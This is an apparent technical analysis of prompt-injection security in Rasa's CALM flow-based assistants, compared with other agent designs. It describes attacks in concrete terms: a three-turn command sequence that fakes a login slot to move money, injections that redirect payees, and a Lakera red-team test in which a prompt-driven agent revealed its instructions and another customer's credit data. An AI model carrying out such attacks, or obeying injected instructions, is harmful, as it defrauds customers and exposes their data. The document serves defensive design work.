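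Rasa's example of replacing a credit card also hides the ordering tool until a field called `order_confirmed` is true, but the developer has allowed the model to set that field. The separate approval step is therefore the more important safeguard here.

### A hardened transfer flow

With these features, a bank using CALM can let the model set only the saved payee and the amount in a transfer, and make every other slot controlled. The table shows one way to do this.

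| Slot | Who may write it | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| `is_logged_in` | Login code, on every turn | The flow can't start unless it is true |
| `payee_id` | The model | Code looks for it among the customer's saved payees |
| `payee_name`, `payee_account` | Code that reads the payee's record | Both come from the same record |
| `amount` | The model | A range rule, then the funds check |
| `has_sufficient_funds` | The funds check | Runs again after every correction |
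| `final_confirmation` | A "Yes" or "No" button | A one-time number ties it to this payee and amount |
| `transfer_successful` | The payment code | Depends on the response from the bank's payment system |

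## What the whitelist guarantees, and on what conditions

Even in the hardened transfer flow, the model chooses the payee and the amount. Whether a bank can accept this depends on what the design is supposed to guarantee, and Rasa has described that guarantee in several ways.

### From a guarantee to "far less room"

Bocklisch and colleagues make the strongest claim. They write that commands can't directly remove or modify flows on the stack, which eliminates "the possibility of a malicious user overriding the business logic". Nichol, a co-author of the paper, made the same promise to customers in a February 2024 blog post, *Going Beyond the LLM Hype*, which lists "a guarantee that users can't override your business logic" among CALM's benefits.

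Rasa's later wording varies, with bold claims still appearing alongside modest ones. The company's white paper first claims that adversarial inputs cannot "trigger unintended behavior", then says later in the same discussion that the impact of prompt injection "can be limited". *The Moltbot / Clawdbot Moment* (Rivera, 2026), a post on Rasa's blog, says that the model "proposes simple next steps" and that the weaknesses testers found in a Rasa agent had limited impact. *Why AI Agent Architecture Matters More Than You Think* (Goerz, 2025), a post that Rasa updated in November 2026, is more cautious. It says that injected instructions have "far less room" to take over the agent and that companies still need to attack their own agents in tests, but it also says that good design "blocks the exploit entirely".

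The claims differ partly because the 2024 one is about business logic, while the later posts also cover what the assistant says to customers. But even for business logic, the 2024 argument has a gap, because it relies only on limits to what commands can do to the stack. Commands can also set slots, which flows use to decide which branch to take, so an attacker who can't remove a check may still be able to make it pass by setting a slot.

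### Assuming the attacker chooses every command

A simple way to test the claim is to assume that the attacker chooses every command, however hard the model is to fool. This is pessimistic, but the result then holds for any model. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents in general, calculating a limit on the risk of irreversible harm that applies to every model whose actions pass a given filter. The paper's reason is that developers replace models within months, so an argument about one model is soon obsolete.

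Some notation makes the test more precise. It is an aid to analysis and not a published theorem about CALM.

- *S* is the set of possible states. A state includes the slots, the stack and any relevant facts in the bank's systems, such as which payments it has made.
- *C* is the set of command lists that the dialogue manager accepts.
- *E* is the set of events that don't come from the model, such as a button click, a successful login or a balance that the bank's system returns.
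- *T*(*s*, *c*, *e*) is the state after one turn that starts in state *s*, with commands *c* and events *e*. *T* is deterministic, so the same three inputs always give the same result.

If the conversation starts in state *s*₀, the states the attacker can reach are:

*R*₀ = {*s*₀}

*R*ₙ₊₁ = *R*ₙ ∪ {*T*(*s*, *c*, *e*) : *s* ∈ *R*ₙ, *c* ∈ *C*, *e* ∈ *E*}

The reachable set *R* is the union of all the *R*ₙ. It contains every state that a sequence of permitted commands, of any length, could produce. The design is safe when every state in *R* is also in *P*, the set of states that satisfy the company's policy.

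*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) frames the problem similarly. It argues that an attacker can always reach some forbidden state when a language model drives an agent directly, so it adds a barrier that rejects any action leading to such a state. A developer has a better chance of working out *R* in advance with a command whitelist, because there are few commands and ordinary code handles everything else.

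Slots such as the amount can take an enormous number of values, but most of the differences don't matter to the policy. For a transfer, it may be enough to record:

- whether the login slot is true, and whether the customer has really logged in (two values each)
- whether the recipient is missing, the person she meant, another saved payee or a stranger (four)
- whether the amount is missing, affordable or too high (three)
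- whether the confirmation slot is true, and whether the bank has paid (two each)

That gives 192 combinations for each position in the flow. A model checker, a program that explores every reachable state of a system, could check them almost instantly.

Writing down the policy is probably harder. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify and enforce safety rules for agents, and calls specification the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated plain English into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. A CALM developer has already written the flow in a structured form, so only the policy needs translating, and a person should do that.

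Commands that are harmless individually can add up to an attack. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which the researchers blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, but it is a good reason to judge a whitelist by the sequences of commands it allows rather than one command at a time.

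A safe result means no injection can break the policy, as long as *T* describes the software correctly. An unsafe result is less conclusive, because the model may never output the commands the attack needs. The test doesn't measure usefulness, since an assistant that refuses everything passes it. Dongol (2026) makes the same point in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* about a monitor that blocks every tool call.

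### Transferring money without logging in

The transfer flow in the 2024 paper has no login step. Suppose the developer adds a start condition that the slot `is_logged_in` must be true. The bank's policy is to pay only after its login system has approved the customer. The flow checks the slot, not the login system, so the policy holds only if the two agree.

First suppose that the model may write the slot and that the dialogue manager accepts the command, which Rasa's documentation leaves unclear. A caller hasn't logged in, but the bank has matched the phone number to an account. The attacker needs three turns:

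| Turn | Commands | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `SetSlot(is_logged_in, true)` | The slot is true, although nobody has logged in |
| 2 | `StartFlow(transfer_money)`, `SetSlot(recipient, Alex)`, `SetSlot(amount, 55)` | The start condition holds, the funds check succeeds and the assistant asks for confirmation |
| 3 | `SetSlot(final_confirmation, true)` | The bank pays Alex |

All these commands are on the whitelist, and the flow carries out every step in the right order. As Bocklisch and colleagues promise, the attacker hasn't removed or modified anything on the stack, but the bank has made a payment that its policy forbids.

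Now suppose that `is_logged_in` is a controlled slot that only the login code can write. The attack is then impossible, because the customer has logged in whenever the slot is true. This condition holds at the start of the conversation, when the slot is false. It still holds after every turn, because no command can change the slot and the login code sets it to true only when the login system has approved the customer. The condition therefore holds in every state in *R*. Since the transfer flow can't start unless the slot is true, every transfer comes after a login.

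This works against any injection, with any model, but only if the proof covers every way to write the slot or start the flow, including typed button payloads and links from other flows. A login could also expire before the customer confirms, so the payment code itself should still check the login.

### Paying the wrong person

A controlled slot can't prevent a payment to the wrong person. The policy requires the bank to pay only the person the customer meant, but the dialogue state doesn't record who that is.

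In one conversation, a customer asks to send $55 to Alex. In another, she asks to send $55 to John, but an injection makes the model put Alex in the recipient slot. If everything else is the same, the dialogue manager receives the same commands in the same state. Because *T* is deterministic, it does the same thing in both conversations. A login check, a funds check or a validation rule can therefore stop the second payment only if it also stops the first.

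The developer can reduce the damage by allowing only saved payees. This removes strangers from *R*, but the model can still pick the wrong payee from the list. To prevent that, the bank needs evidence that the model can't produce. A click on a confirmation button works because it is an event in *E*, not a command in *C*. If the payment code requires the click, no sequence of commands is enough to move the money.

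What the click approves also matters. Dongol uses a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to analyse two versions of an agent that replies to emails. In the first version, the user's approval lets the agent send one message, whatever it contains. An injection that takes effect just after the approval can make the agent send the user's private data to the attacker instead of the approved reply. In the second version, the approval covers the exact reply, so the agent can't use it to send anything else. A confirmation slot has the first version's weakness if it contains only "true", but not if it contains a one-time number for a particular payee and amount.

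Even then, the customer might click "Yes" without reading the name, so the only guarantee is that the bank won't pay an order without showing it to her and getting her approval.

Bocklisch and colleagues are therefore right that an injection can't rewrite a flow. Even an attacker who chooses every command can't delete the funds check or add a new step. But if the business logic includes the rule that customers must log in first, its protection depends on which slots the developer has made controlled. By default, CALM lets the model write slots.

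### The action-selector pattern

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make an even broader claim, that their action-selector pattern makes agents "immune to prompt injections". In this pattern, the model only picks predefined actions and never sees the results. They compare it to a "switch" statement, which programmers use to choose one branch from a fixed list. For example, a customer service model could have three actions: fetch a link to the customer's last order, direct her to the settings page for her password, or direct her to the settings page for her payment details.

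This is convincing for indirect injection, because the model never reads text that an attacker hides in an order record. But the model does read the customer's own message, so she may be able to make it choose any action on the list. She gains nothing from these three actions, because she could open the same pages herself. If the list included a refund, the company would need checks in code, as it does with CALM.

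The actions can also be templates, such as a prewritten database query with blanks for the model to fill in. These blanks carry the same risk as slots that the model can write. For instance, if the model could fill in the customer number in a query for recent orders, an injection might retrieve someone else's orders, so code should take that number from the login instead.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the pattern to a furniture shop's chatbot, which answers questions about products and handles returns, cancellations and installation appointments. They consider injections in the shop's own data unlikely, as long as the chatbot doesn't look up product reviews. A customer might try to return another customer's order, but the shop can prevent this by requiring a login or limiting each session to one customer's data. The researchers worry more that someone could trick a customer into pasting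 in a prompt that sends her data elsewhere, or that a user could make the bot say something embarrassing and publish a screenshot.

One possible defence is a classifier that decides whether each message is about furniture. An attacker can get past it by asking about a sofa and something unrelated in the same message, because the classifier makes only one decision for the whole message.

The action-selector version is stricter. The developers list requests that an honest customer might make, and the system compares each message with those requests. It can do this, for example, by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings. If the best match is close enough, the system carries out that request from the list. An attacker can still manipulate the embedding, but the worst result should be that the system carries out an unwanted request from the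 list, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues presume that all of those are safe.

The disadvantage is that the system also blocks honest requests that the developers didn't think of. Suppose a customer wants to swap two of her six dining chairs for a different colour, and the closest entry on the list is returning an order. The bot refuses to help if the similarity threshold is high, and may start a return for all six chairs if it is low. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues don't measure how often such mistakes happen.

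CALM should make fewer of them, because it uses embeddings only to shortlist flows and then has a language model read the conversation. It is more likely to understand an unusual request, but it can't exchange chairs either if nobody has written a flow for that.

### When results return to the model

The claim of immunity depends on the model never receiving the results of its actions, and CALM doesn't fully meet that condition. Results can reach the model through the conversation history and through stored slots, since the developer's code may have copied some slot values from the bank's records. Rasa's *How an LLM-based Command Generator Works*, a newer version of the documentation, still describes prompts that contain both the history and the slot values.

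The model receives this material later than it would in a prompt-driven agent. Such an agent typically reads each tool call's result before choosing the next call, so an injection can redirect it mid-task. If a CALM flow fetches a payment reference that contains an injection, the injection can't affect the commands until the customer writes again.

This feedback doesn't make *R* larger, because *R* is already defined for an attacker who chooses every command, but it does change who the attacker can be. If the model never reads outside text, a stranger can influence the commands only by getting the customer to type or paste something. Once the assistant has shown the customer a stranger's payment reference, that stranger may be able to influence the commands directly.

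According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), all deterministic defences against prompt injection share the idea that an agent shouldn't make decisions based on untrusted data. CALM's default prompts don't ensure this. The confirmation button is therefore more important in CALM than it would be in a true action selector, where a wrong recipient would more often be the result of a misunderstanding rather than an attack.

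Rasa lets developers change what the model reads by replacing the prompt template. They could leave out the slot values, although the model might then handle corrections less well. Leaving out the history would do much more harm, since the model needs it to work out what words like "him" refer to. It would be better to keep strangers' text out of the assistant's replies, for example by linking to the bank's statement page instead of listing recent payments in the chat.

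A system can also let the model read outside text but take away its dangerous permissions first. Dongol calls this a fence and proves a guarantee for agents that follow a fixed plan. If the system withdraws every tool that an injection could use by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives the tools back, an injection can't reveal anything to the attacker that the plan wouldn't have revealed anyway. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the moment at which the model obeys doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. It covers leaks but not attacks that only make the agent act, such as by making a bank transfer.

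A CALM developer could still borrow the idea. Code would set a controlled slot just before the assistant displays outside text, and the transfer flow would block payment while that slot is true. The flow would have to check the slot immediately before the payment as well as at the start, because an interrupted transfer may already be on the stack. A customer who looked at her recent payments couldn't then make a transfer in the same conversation, so most banks would probably prefer a confirmation button.

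### Plan-then-execute, dual models and CaMeL

Some assistants have to work with outside text, for example to summarise an email or pay an invoice. Several designs allow this but restrict what the text can influence.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a list of tool calls based on the user's request before it reads anything else. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to send today's schedule to her boss. The plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. An injection in a calendar entry can't add another tool call or change the address, but it can change the text of the email.

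CALM is stricter than a fixed plan in one way, because the developer writes the steps of each task and even the user can't make the model invent new ones. But the model chooses commands again after every message, so outside text it has read by then may make it start a flow the user never asked for, which a fixed plan would prevent.

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, connects them. If the user asks for a summary of her latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1` without seeing its contents, the quarantined model writes the summary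 and the controller displays it. The privileged model can receive the quarantined model's answer only if it is something code can check, such as a label from a fixed list. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant less pleasant to use.

Separating the models also leaves a version of the wrong-person problem. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that the separation protects the choice of steps but not necessarily the data in them. For example, if the quarantined model extracts an account number from an invoice, an injection in the invoice could make it return the attacker's number instead. The assistant would then pay the attacker while following its plan exactly.

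CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this weakness. According to Willison, it converts the user's command into steps in a Python-like language, then checks each step's inputs and outputs to make sure that data goes only to the right places. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) explains that, for these checks, CaMeL labels each value with its origin and the permissions that apply to it. A bank could use these labels to block any payment to an account number that came from an email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, CaMeL was substantially more secure than simpler measures such as marking untrusted text, and made the agents only modestly less useful.

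Adding labels to CALM's slots wouldn't achieve the same thing. A single model reads both the customer's messages and any outside text in the history, so anything in the prompt may have influenced the value it puts in the recipient slot. An accurate label would have to list every source in the prompt. For the labels to be useful, a separate model would have to read the outside text.

The table compares the designs by what each attacker can influence.

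| Design | What outside text can influence | What the user's own injection can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | None of the model's choices | Which listed actions run, and any blanks the model fills in |
| CALM with default prompts | Which flows start and what goes in writable slots, from the next message on | Which flows start and what goes in writable slots |
| Plan-then-execute | The contents of planned tool calls | The whole plan |
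| Dual models | Values that the quarantined model extracts | Anything the privileged model can do |
| CaMeL | Extracted values, if the policies allow their use | The steps of the program, within the policies |

The last column matters more to a bank than to someone with a personal assistant. Willison's design assumes that the user is trustworthy, and Tallam and Miller list the same assumption among CaMeL's weaknesses. The assumption is reasonable for an email assistant, because the user has nothing to gain by attacking her own inbox, but not for a bank, whose customers may be the attackers. The bank could defend against both customers and strangers by keeping the developer-written flows and adding a quarantined model to read invoices. Code would then check each value from an invoice before the flow used it, and the customer would still have to approve the payee and the amount.

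## What a red-team comparison found, and the cost in flexibility

The most direct evidence of what skilled attackers achieve in practice, rather than what the permitted commands could let them do, comes from a red-team test. In such a test, security specialists attack a system with its developer's permission. *Rasa Agent Analysis*, by the AI security company Lakera, describes a September 2025 test in which the company attacked two mock assistants for car buyers, one built on Rasa's flows and the other prompt-driven.

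### Two assistants for car buyers

Both assistants recommended cars, calculated loan payments, checked whether a customer qualified for a loan and searched dealers' stock. The flow-based assistant's replies came from templates, but Rasa switched on the rephraser, an optional step in which a language model rewords them. The prompt-driven agent's instructions kept it tightly to its task.

Both assistants could also search the web. Neither had guardrails, such as moderation filters, although Lakera recommends them for real deployments.

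Rasa designed the comparison and built both assistants, aiming for a realistic and reasonably strong version of each approach. It published the code so that others could repeat the test. Lakera sorted its findings into seven categories and rated the severity of each.

| Category | Flow-based assistant | Prompt-driven agent |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying injected instructions | Medium | High |
| Leaking confidential information | None | High |
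| Producing offensive or unsafe content | None | High |
| Explaining crimes or other dangerous acts | Low | High |
| Reproducing others' intellectual property | Low | High |
| Abuse of the application or its tools | Low | High |
| Attacks on the infrastructure | None | High |

The medium rating came from the rephraser, which reads part of the recent conversation. The testers used it to make the assistant introduce itself under another name and as another company's bot, reply in Spanish, and add emojis or irrelevant facts. Lakera considered these effects minor, partly because the rephraser sees at most 90 characters of each exchange. The testers wrote in Chinese to fit more into that limit and got the assistant to insert one line of a Taylor Swift song, which led to the low rating on intellectual property. These attacks changed the wording of replies, but Lakera doesn't report that any of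 them changed the steps of a flow.

The testers also asked how thieves steal cars. The assistant replied with general information from the web, for example that many Hyundai and Kia models lack immobilisers, and didn't explain any method. Lakera rated this "low" rather than "none", although it found no substantive harmful output.

The low rating for application abuse is the most relevant to a command whitelist. A tester packed requests for many flows into one message of at most 420 characters, and the assistant responded to all of them in one turn. An attacker could use this to run up the company's computing bill while sending too few messages to trigger a rate limit. In CALM, the model starts flows by issuing commands, and it can issue several at once. This is therefore the only finding in which the testers exploited the whitelist itself, although Lakera describes the attempt as an attack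 on the rephraser.

This finding is easy to miss in Rasa's own accounts. In a table on Rasa's blog, Goerz changes the category in the corresponding row to "Data Exposure" and notes only that no data leaked between users. Rivera writes that the only vulnerabilities came from the rephraser, whereas Lakera wrote that most of them did.

### How the prompt-driven agent failed

The prompt-driven agent had a high-severity finding in every category. Its instructions offered some protection, since the testers often needed many turns to move it away from cars. After that, it produced hate speech, copyrighted text and instructions for crimes. Fake system messages also made it reveal its instructions and tool descriptions, which an attacker could use to plan a more precise attack.

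The agent disclosed another customer's credit score and debt-to-income ratio, which is the most serious result for a bank. Lakera acknowledges the obvious objection that no real lender would let an assistant look up every customer's records. It replies that prompt-driven agents need extra safeguards because they are so flexible, and that these safeguards make them less efficient and adaptable.

This reply is only partly convincing because a flow-based assistant also needs code that takes the customer number from the login. So the leak is stronger evidence for access controls than for flows.

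The infrastructure rating has even less to do with architecture. One demanding request stalled the prompt-driven agent for 45 seconds and blocked every other user. Lakera attributes this to how Rasa's developers handled simultaneous requests in this agent. Rasa's marketing omits that qualification, and Goerz (2025), in *Rasa Agent Significantly Outperforms Prompt-Based LLM in Security Test*, uses the stall as an example of the flow-based design's advantage.

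### How much the ratings can show

Most of the seven categories concern what an assistant says. A flow-based assistant has a large advantage in these categories because it sends mostly prewritten replies. This helps a company that worries about screenshots of embarrassing replies. But a prompt-driven agent could also use prewritten replies for sensitive topics, and a whitelist assistant could let a model write every reply, so these ratings are mainly evidence about the effect of prewritten replies.

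The test provides much less evidence about business logic. Goerz lists the prompt-driven agent's four tools, which the testers had extracted. They searched for cars, researched them on the web, calculated a loan and checked whether a customer qualified for one. None of them could move money, buy a car or change an account, so the test couldn't show whether an injection can get an unauthorised payment past a flow. Lakera also doesn't describe any attempt to write to a protected slot, such as one that records a successful login.

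Lakera's testers mainly attacked directly, by typing into the chat. Lakera's list of attack types includes hidden instructions, and it classes a few of the prompt-driven agent's failures as indirect, but its evidence consists of typed messages. It doesn't describe planting an injection on a web page for either assistant to find. The test is therefore informative about attacks by a dishonest customer but provides little evidence about attacks by a stranger who wants to harm an honest one.

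Lakera reports neither how many attacks it tried nor how many succeeded. A severity rating measures how bad an outcome was, so an attack that succeeded on the first attempt and one that succeeded on the five-hundredth could receive the same rating. The missing numbers matter even more where the rating is "none". If ten independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, compared with about 0.3% after 1,000 failures. These limits are only a rough guide, because red-teamers adapt their attacks as they go.

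Rasa's *AI Agent Security Starts with Architecture*, the page from which customers download the report, advertises "7x fewer security failures" and 100% containment of data leakage and content safety attempts. Lakera's ratings are consistent with the 100% figure, but it means little without the number of attempts. The sevenfold figure is harder to explain, because the prompt-driven agent had findings in seven categories and the flow-based assistant in four, a ratio of less than two. Counting only medium and high ratings would give seven to one, but Rasa doesn't say how it calculated the figure.

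The two assistants also differed in ways unrelated to flows. One message that Goerz prints from the attack on the prompt-driven agent is about 500 characters long. The flow-based assistant accepted only 420, so this attack would have failed there because of its length. A developer could add the same limit to a prompt-driven agent in a few minutes. To measure the effect of the whitelist, the testers would have had to keep the length limit, data access and reply style the same in both assistants.

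Lakera is a separate company, but Rivera writes that Rasa "partnered with" it on the assessment, and the two companies promoted the findings together in a November 2025 webinar, Rasa's *Mind the Security Gap* (2025). Rasa sells the flow-based design and also built the prompt-driven agent it was compared with. Two of that agent's seven high ratings depend partly on faults that a developer with a stake in its success would probably have fixed, though Rasa did not necessarily weaken it on purpose.

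The results are also more than a year old. The prompt-driven agent ran on a model from September 2025 or earlier, and the newest models resist injection much better, so the gap in the ratings might be smaller today. The results for the flow-based assistant may also be out of date, since Rasa has changed how several commands work.

Lakera's test is good evidence that it is much harder to get embarrassing output from a flow-based assistant with mostly prewritten replies than from a lightly protected prompt-driven agent. Hardly any of the reported attacks tested whether customers can override the business logic, so the test is weak evidence for the stronger claim that they can't.

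### The price in flexibility

Lakera also compared how well the two assistants served ordinary users. The flow-based assistant moved customers quickly from choosing a car to financing it, while the prompt-driven agent sometimes didn't get to financing unless the customer raised it. The flow-based assistant also behaved much the same from one session to the next. The prompt-driven agent's advice was sometimes very relevant and sometimes irrelevant.

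The prompt-driven agent was better at requests that didn't fit a standard process. When a customer described a family's particular needs, it adapted its advice, while the flow-based assistant continued with its planned questions. A customer who asked about something outside the active flow sometimes had to rephrase the question or give up. In some conversations the flow-based assistant looped or kept repeating its questions about financing. Lakera concludes that the flow-based design made the assistant more predictable but less flexible, and that users often found it less helpful.

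These findings are Lakera's impressions, illustrated with screenshots. Lakera doesn't report how many tasks users completed or how long they took, and it warns that some shortcomings on both sides may come from unfinished prototypes. A developer could fix some of the rigid behaviour by writing more flows, but someone would have to anticipate each one, which is work that a prompt-driven agent makes unnecessary.

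Rasa's descriptions of this trade-off conflict. In the post on the security test, Goerz says the report concluded that the flow-based assistant did well "without sacrificing flexibility", which is close to the opposite of what Lakera wrote. Later in the same post, Goerz calls the trade-off between security and flexibility an "immutable law". Rivera is more straightforward and accepts that companies give up some conversational flexibility in exchange for control.

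CALM seems far more flexible than the intent classifiers that preceded it. Bocklisch and colleagues built the same assistant twice, once with CALM and once with an intent classifier. The assistant was for a travel rewards bank account and handled transfers, contacts, replacement cards and restaurant searches, among other tasks. In tests on 71 conversations averaging 7.8 turns, the CALM version passed 68 (95.8%) and the intent classifier version passed 34 (47.9%).

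In the largest category, CALM passed all 24 conversations and the classifier version passed 22. Nearly all the difference came from the other 47 conversations, of which CALM passed 44 and the classifier version 12. CALM did particularly well when customers corrected themselves or said something ambiguous, because it has built-in routines for such cases, while the classifier version's developers had to program each one individually.

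The CALM version also needed fewer lines of code and data (1,169 against 1,713), so its higher pass rate didn't come from extra work. The older version could probably have passed more tests if its developers had kept working on it.

The researchers caution against relying too heavily on these numbers. They built both versions with the 71 conversations as a guide, so a high score partly shows that the developers built what the tests required. Each conversation takes a different path through the tasks, not a different way of phrasing the same request, and none includes an attack. The comparison is with an intent classifier, so it doesn't measure how much flexibility a company loses by choosing CALM over a prompt-driven agent.

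### What independent researchers have measured

No research group independent of the vendors appears to have published a test from 2025 or 2026 that compares attacks on an assistant with developer-written flows and on a prompt-driven agent. But several groups have run tests that address parts of the question, and some have measured the loss of flexibility more carefully than Lakera did.

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested their own monitor, FORGE. The model still plans its own steps, but code checks each action against written rules before it runs and blocks any action that breaks one. This is looser than a flow because the rules forbid actions but don't prescribe a sequence. Like a flow, though, the monitor works whether or not an injection has misled the model.

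The comparison used AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks. An agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, went through 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, five times each. The table shows the results when the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
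|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model shortlists the permitted tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| Rules on each action and its target | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| No important actions after reading untrusted text | Under 1% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The tool shortlist is the most like a command whitelist of these, but a model draws it up for each request, whereas a developer fixes CALM's list in advance. The shortlist prevented more than three-quarters of the successful attacks and lowered the task completion rate by about ten percentage points. The strictest rule, which blocks important actions once the agent has read untrusted text, was hardly more secure than the rules on individual actions but prevented about half of the tasks they allowed. A developer who wants CALM to block transfers after displaying a stranger's text can expect to lose some legitimate tasks too, though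 not necessarily as large a share.

Palumbo and colleagues found no such loss in customer service. They translated the rules of an airline and a shop into code and tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with simulated customers. With the monitor on, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. When the monitor blocked a mistake, it sent the agent the reason, so the agent could try something else. The benefit varied between models, with GPT-5.2's success rate at the airline rising by 14.5 points and Gemini's falling by 1.5.

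The two results are compatible. A rule against refunds that the company would never grant blocks only mistakes, while a rule against acting on outside text also blocks legitimate work that depends on that text. Most of a bank's checks are like the refund rule, which suggests that moving them into code would block little legitimate work. However, the customer-service test measured ordinary service, not resistance to attack.

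Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, examined another advantage of flows, that code keeps track of the task. They gave an agent a purchasing plan with steps such as requesting quotes and selecting a vendor. A simulated user then asked for the steps out of order, cancelled one and asked the agent to redo another. The agent succeeded only if it carried out every permitted step exactly once and did nothing else.

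With only the transcript to show which steps were complete, the open model Qwen3-235B succeeded in 38% of plans with ten steps. Adding an accurate checklist of completed steps to the prompt raised this to 55%, and giving the model a direct instruction on each turn, such as telling it that a step was already done, raised it to 84%. When code also refused any step that broke the rules, the agent succeeded in 98% of plans. The differences were smaller when the model reasoned before each reply, with success rates of 80% using the transcript alone and 95% with enforcement in code. For a bank, this supports keeping business logic in code even when nobody is attacking, particularly if the assistant runs on a cheaper model.

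Enforcement made the system more sensitive to misunderstandings, though. A separate call to the model had to match each request to a step in the plan, much as CALM's command generator matches a message to a flow. When the researchers had another model reword all the requests, the share of correct matches fell only from 100% to just under 98%. But each plan involved 44 turns, and a single mistake could ruin it, so success with enforcement fell from 100% to 78%. The agent that worked from the transcript alone did no worse with the reworded requests. The CALM paper's 71 conversations did not include this kind of variation in phrasing, so CALM's pass rate with real customers could be noticeably lower than 95.8%.

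The benefit also depends on code enforcing the plan. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) compares agents that decide one step at a time with agents that write themselves a plan first. Across four models, with 500 attacks on each version, attacks succeeded on average 90.55% of the time without a plan and 79.05% with one. The plan helped a little, but it was only guidance, which a manipulated model could abandon. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) covers systems in which several models pass work along a chain, and reports that prompt injection succeeded in 61% to 72% of attempts. A diagram of orderly steps therefore doesn't show that a product is secure, and a company should find out whether code or a model enforces those steps.

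Two literature reviews also describe drawbacks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that designs which isolate untrusted data may make agents much less useful for complex tasks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says that strict limits on actions provide strong guarantees but reduce flexibility. It also points out that studies use different agents, attacks and definitions of success, so nobody can rank the designs by comparing percentages from separate papers.

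Researchers already have most of what they would need for a direct comparison. *Beyond IVR* (2026) is a benchmark of how well customer-support agents follow company procedures. It includes one agent that receives the whole procedure in a single prompt and another that is guided through it step by step by a state machine, with access only to the current step's tools. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) provides 100 scripts, covering ten common situations, in which customers try to manipulate a service agent for profit. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) adds an automated attacker that studies the company's policy before planning what to say.

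A useful test would run prompt injection attacks against assistants with and without a command whitelist, giving both the same model, message limit and access to customer data. Researchers would also give both a valuable target, such as a simulated bank account, and place injections in payment references as well as in the chat. They could then measure the number of unauthorised transfers per thousand attempts and the share of honest customers whose requests were completed.

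## Permitted commands used for the wrong purpose

When the dialogue manager receives a command to store an order number, it can check that the slot exists and that the value has the right type, but not whether the order belongs to the customer or whether she mentioned it. A command can therefore be on the whitelist and still be wrong. This is the main remaining weakness in how a carefully built CALM assistant gets from a customer's message to the company's action.

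### Another customer's order

Suppose a shop's assistant has a flow for cancelling orders, with one slot for the order number. A customer enters another customer's order number. The model copies it into the slot, and the flow passes it to the shop's order system. If that system cancels the order without checking who placed it, the other customer loses her order. This attack doesn't require an injection, because the model has interpreted the request correctly.

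A model may refuse such requests, but not consistently. Pixelworx's *AI Agents Don't Know Whose Data They're Looking At*, an August 2026 post by a software company, describes a developer's test on a mock shop. He asked agents running on three models to look up and cancel a stranger's order. When the tools did not check who owned the order, the most advanced model refused every cancellation but completed every lookup. When the tools did check, none of the models leaked anything, and customers could still see their own orders. This is a second-hand account of a small test, but the pattern is plausible because a lookup resembles the agent's routine work.

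The remedy is to tie authorisation to the login session. The order system should take the customer number from the session and search only that customer's orders for the number in the slot. If the order belongs to another customer, the system should give the same "not found" reply as for a number that doesn't exist, so nobody can use the assistant to discover valid order numbers.

*Rogue Agents*, a post by the communications software company Twilio, recommends treating the model as an untrusted client, even when the code that calls it runs on the business's own server. The business's systems then have to validate what the model sends and determine who it is acting for. In one of Rasa's examples for Mantle, only the verification tool writes the customer number, and the other skills read it. A CALM developer can do much the same with a controlled slot, as long as the order system also checks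 the session.

A single flow or tool name can cover several permissions. Rasa advises companies to list everything that a broadly named tool such as `update_customer` can do. Changing a newsletter preference is harmless, but changing the phone number that receives login codes could let a thief take over the account. These changes need different authorisation, even if one flow handles both.

### The right customer, the wrong destination

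Session checks don't stop a thief who has the customer's login details, because the session appears to be the customer's. Rivera's tutorial for Mantle, *Replacement-card assistant with Rasa address checks*, gives the example of a caller who passes the identity check, reports a stolen bank card and asks for a new one to be sent to an address she gives on the call. If she is a thief using a stolen passphrase, a bank that agrees to the request will post the card to her.

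The new address has the same fields as one the bank already holds, so the ordering tool can't distinguish them by their form. In Rivera's *Saved and caller-supplied card addresses in Rasa*, the tool therefore compares the requested address with the customer's saved addresses. The comparison function has no parameter for the address's origin, so the model can't label a new address as saved. A saved address requires a medium level of verification, and a new one requires a higher level, such as a one-time code.

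An attacker could respond by first adding his address to the account. The tutorial's code blocks sending a card to any address saved less than seven days ago. The seven days are an arbitrary choice for a fictional bank, but the same idea would work for transfers. A bank could require an extra verification code, or set a lower limit, for payees added within the past week.

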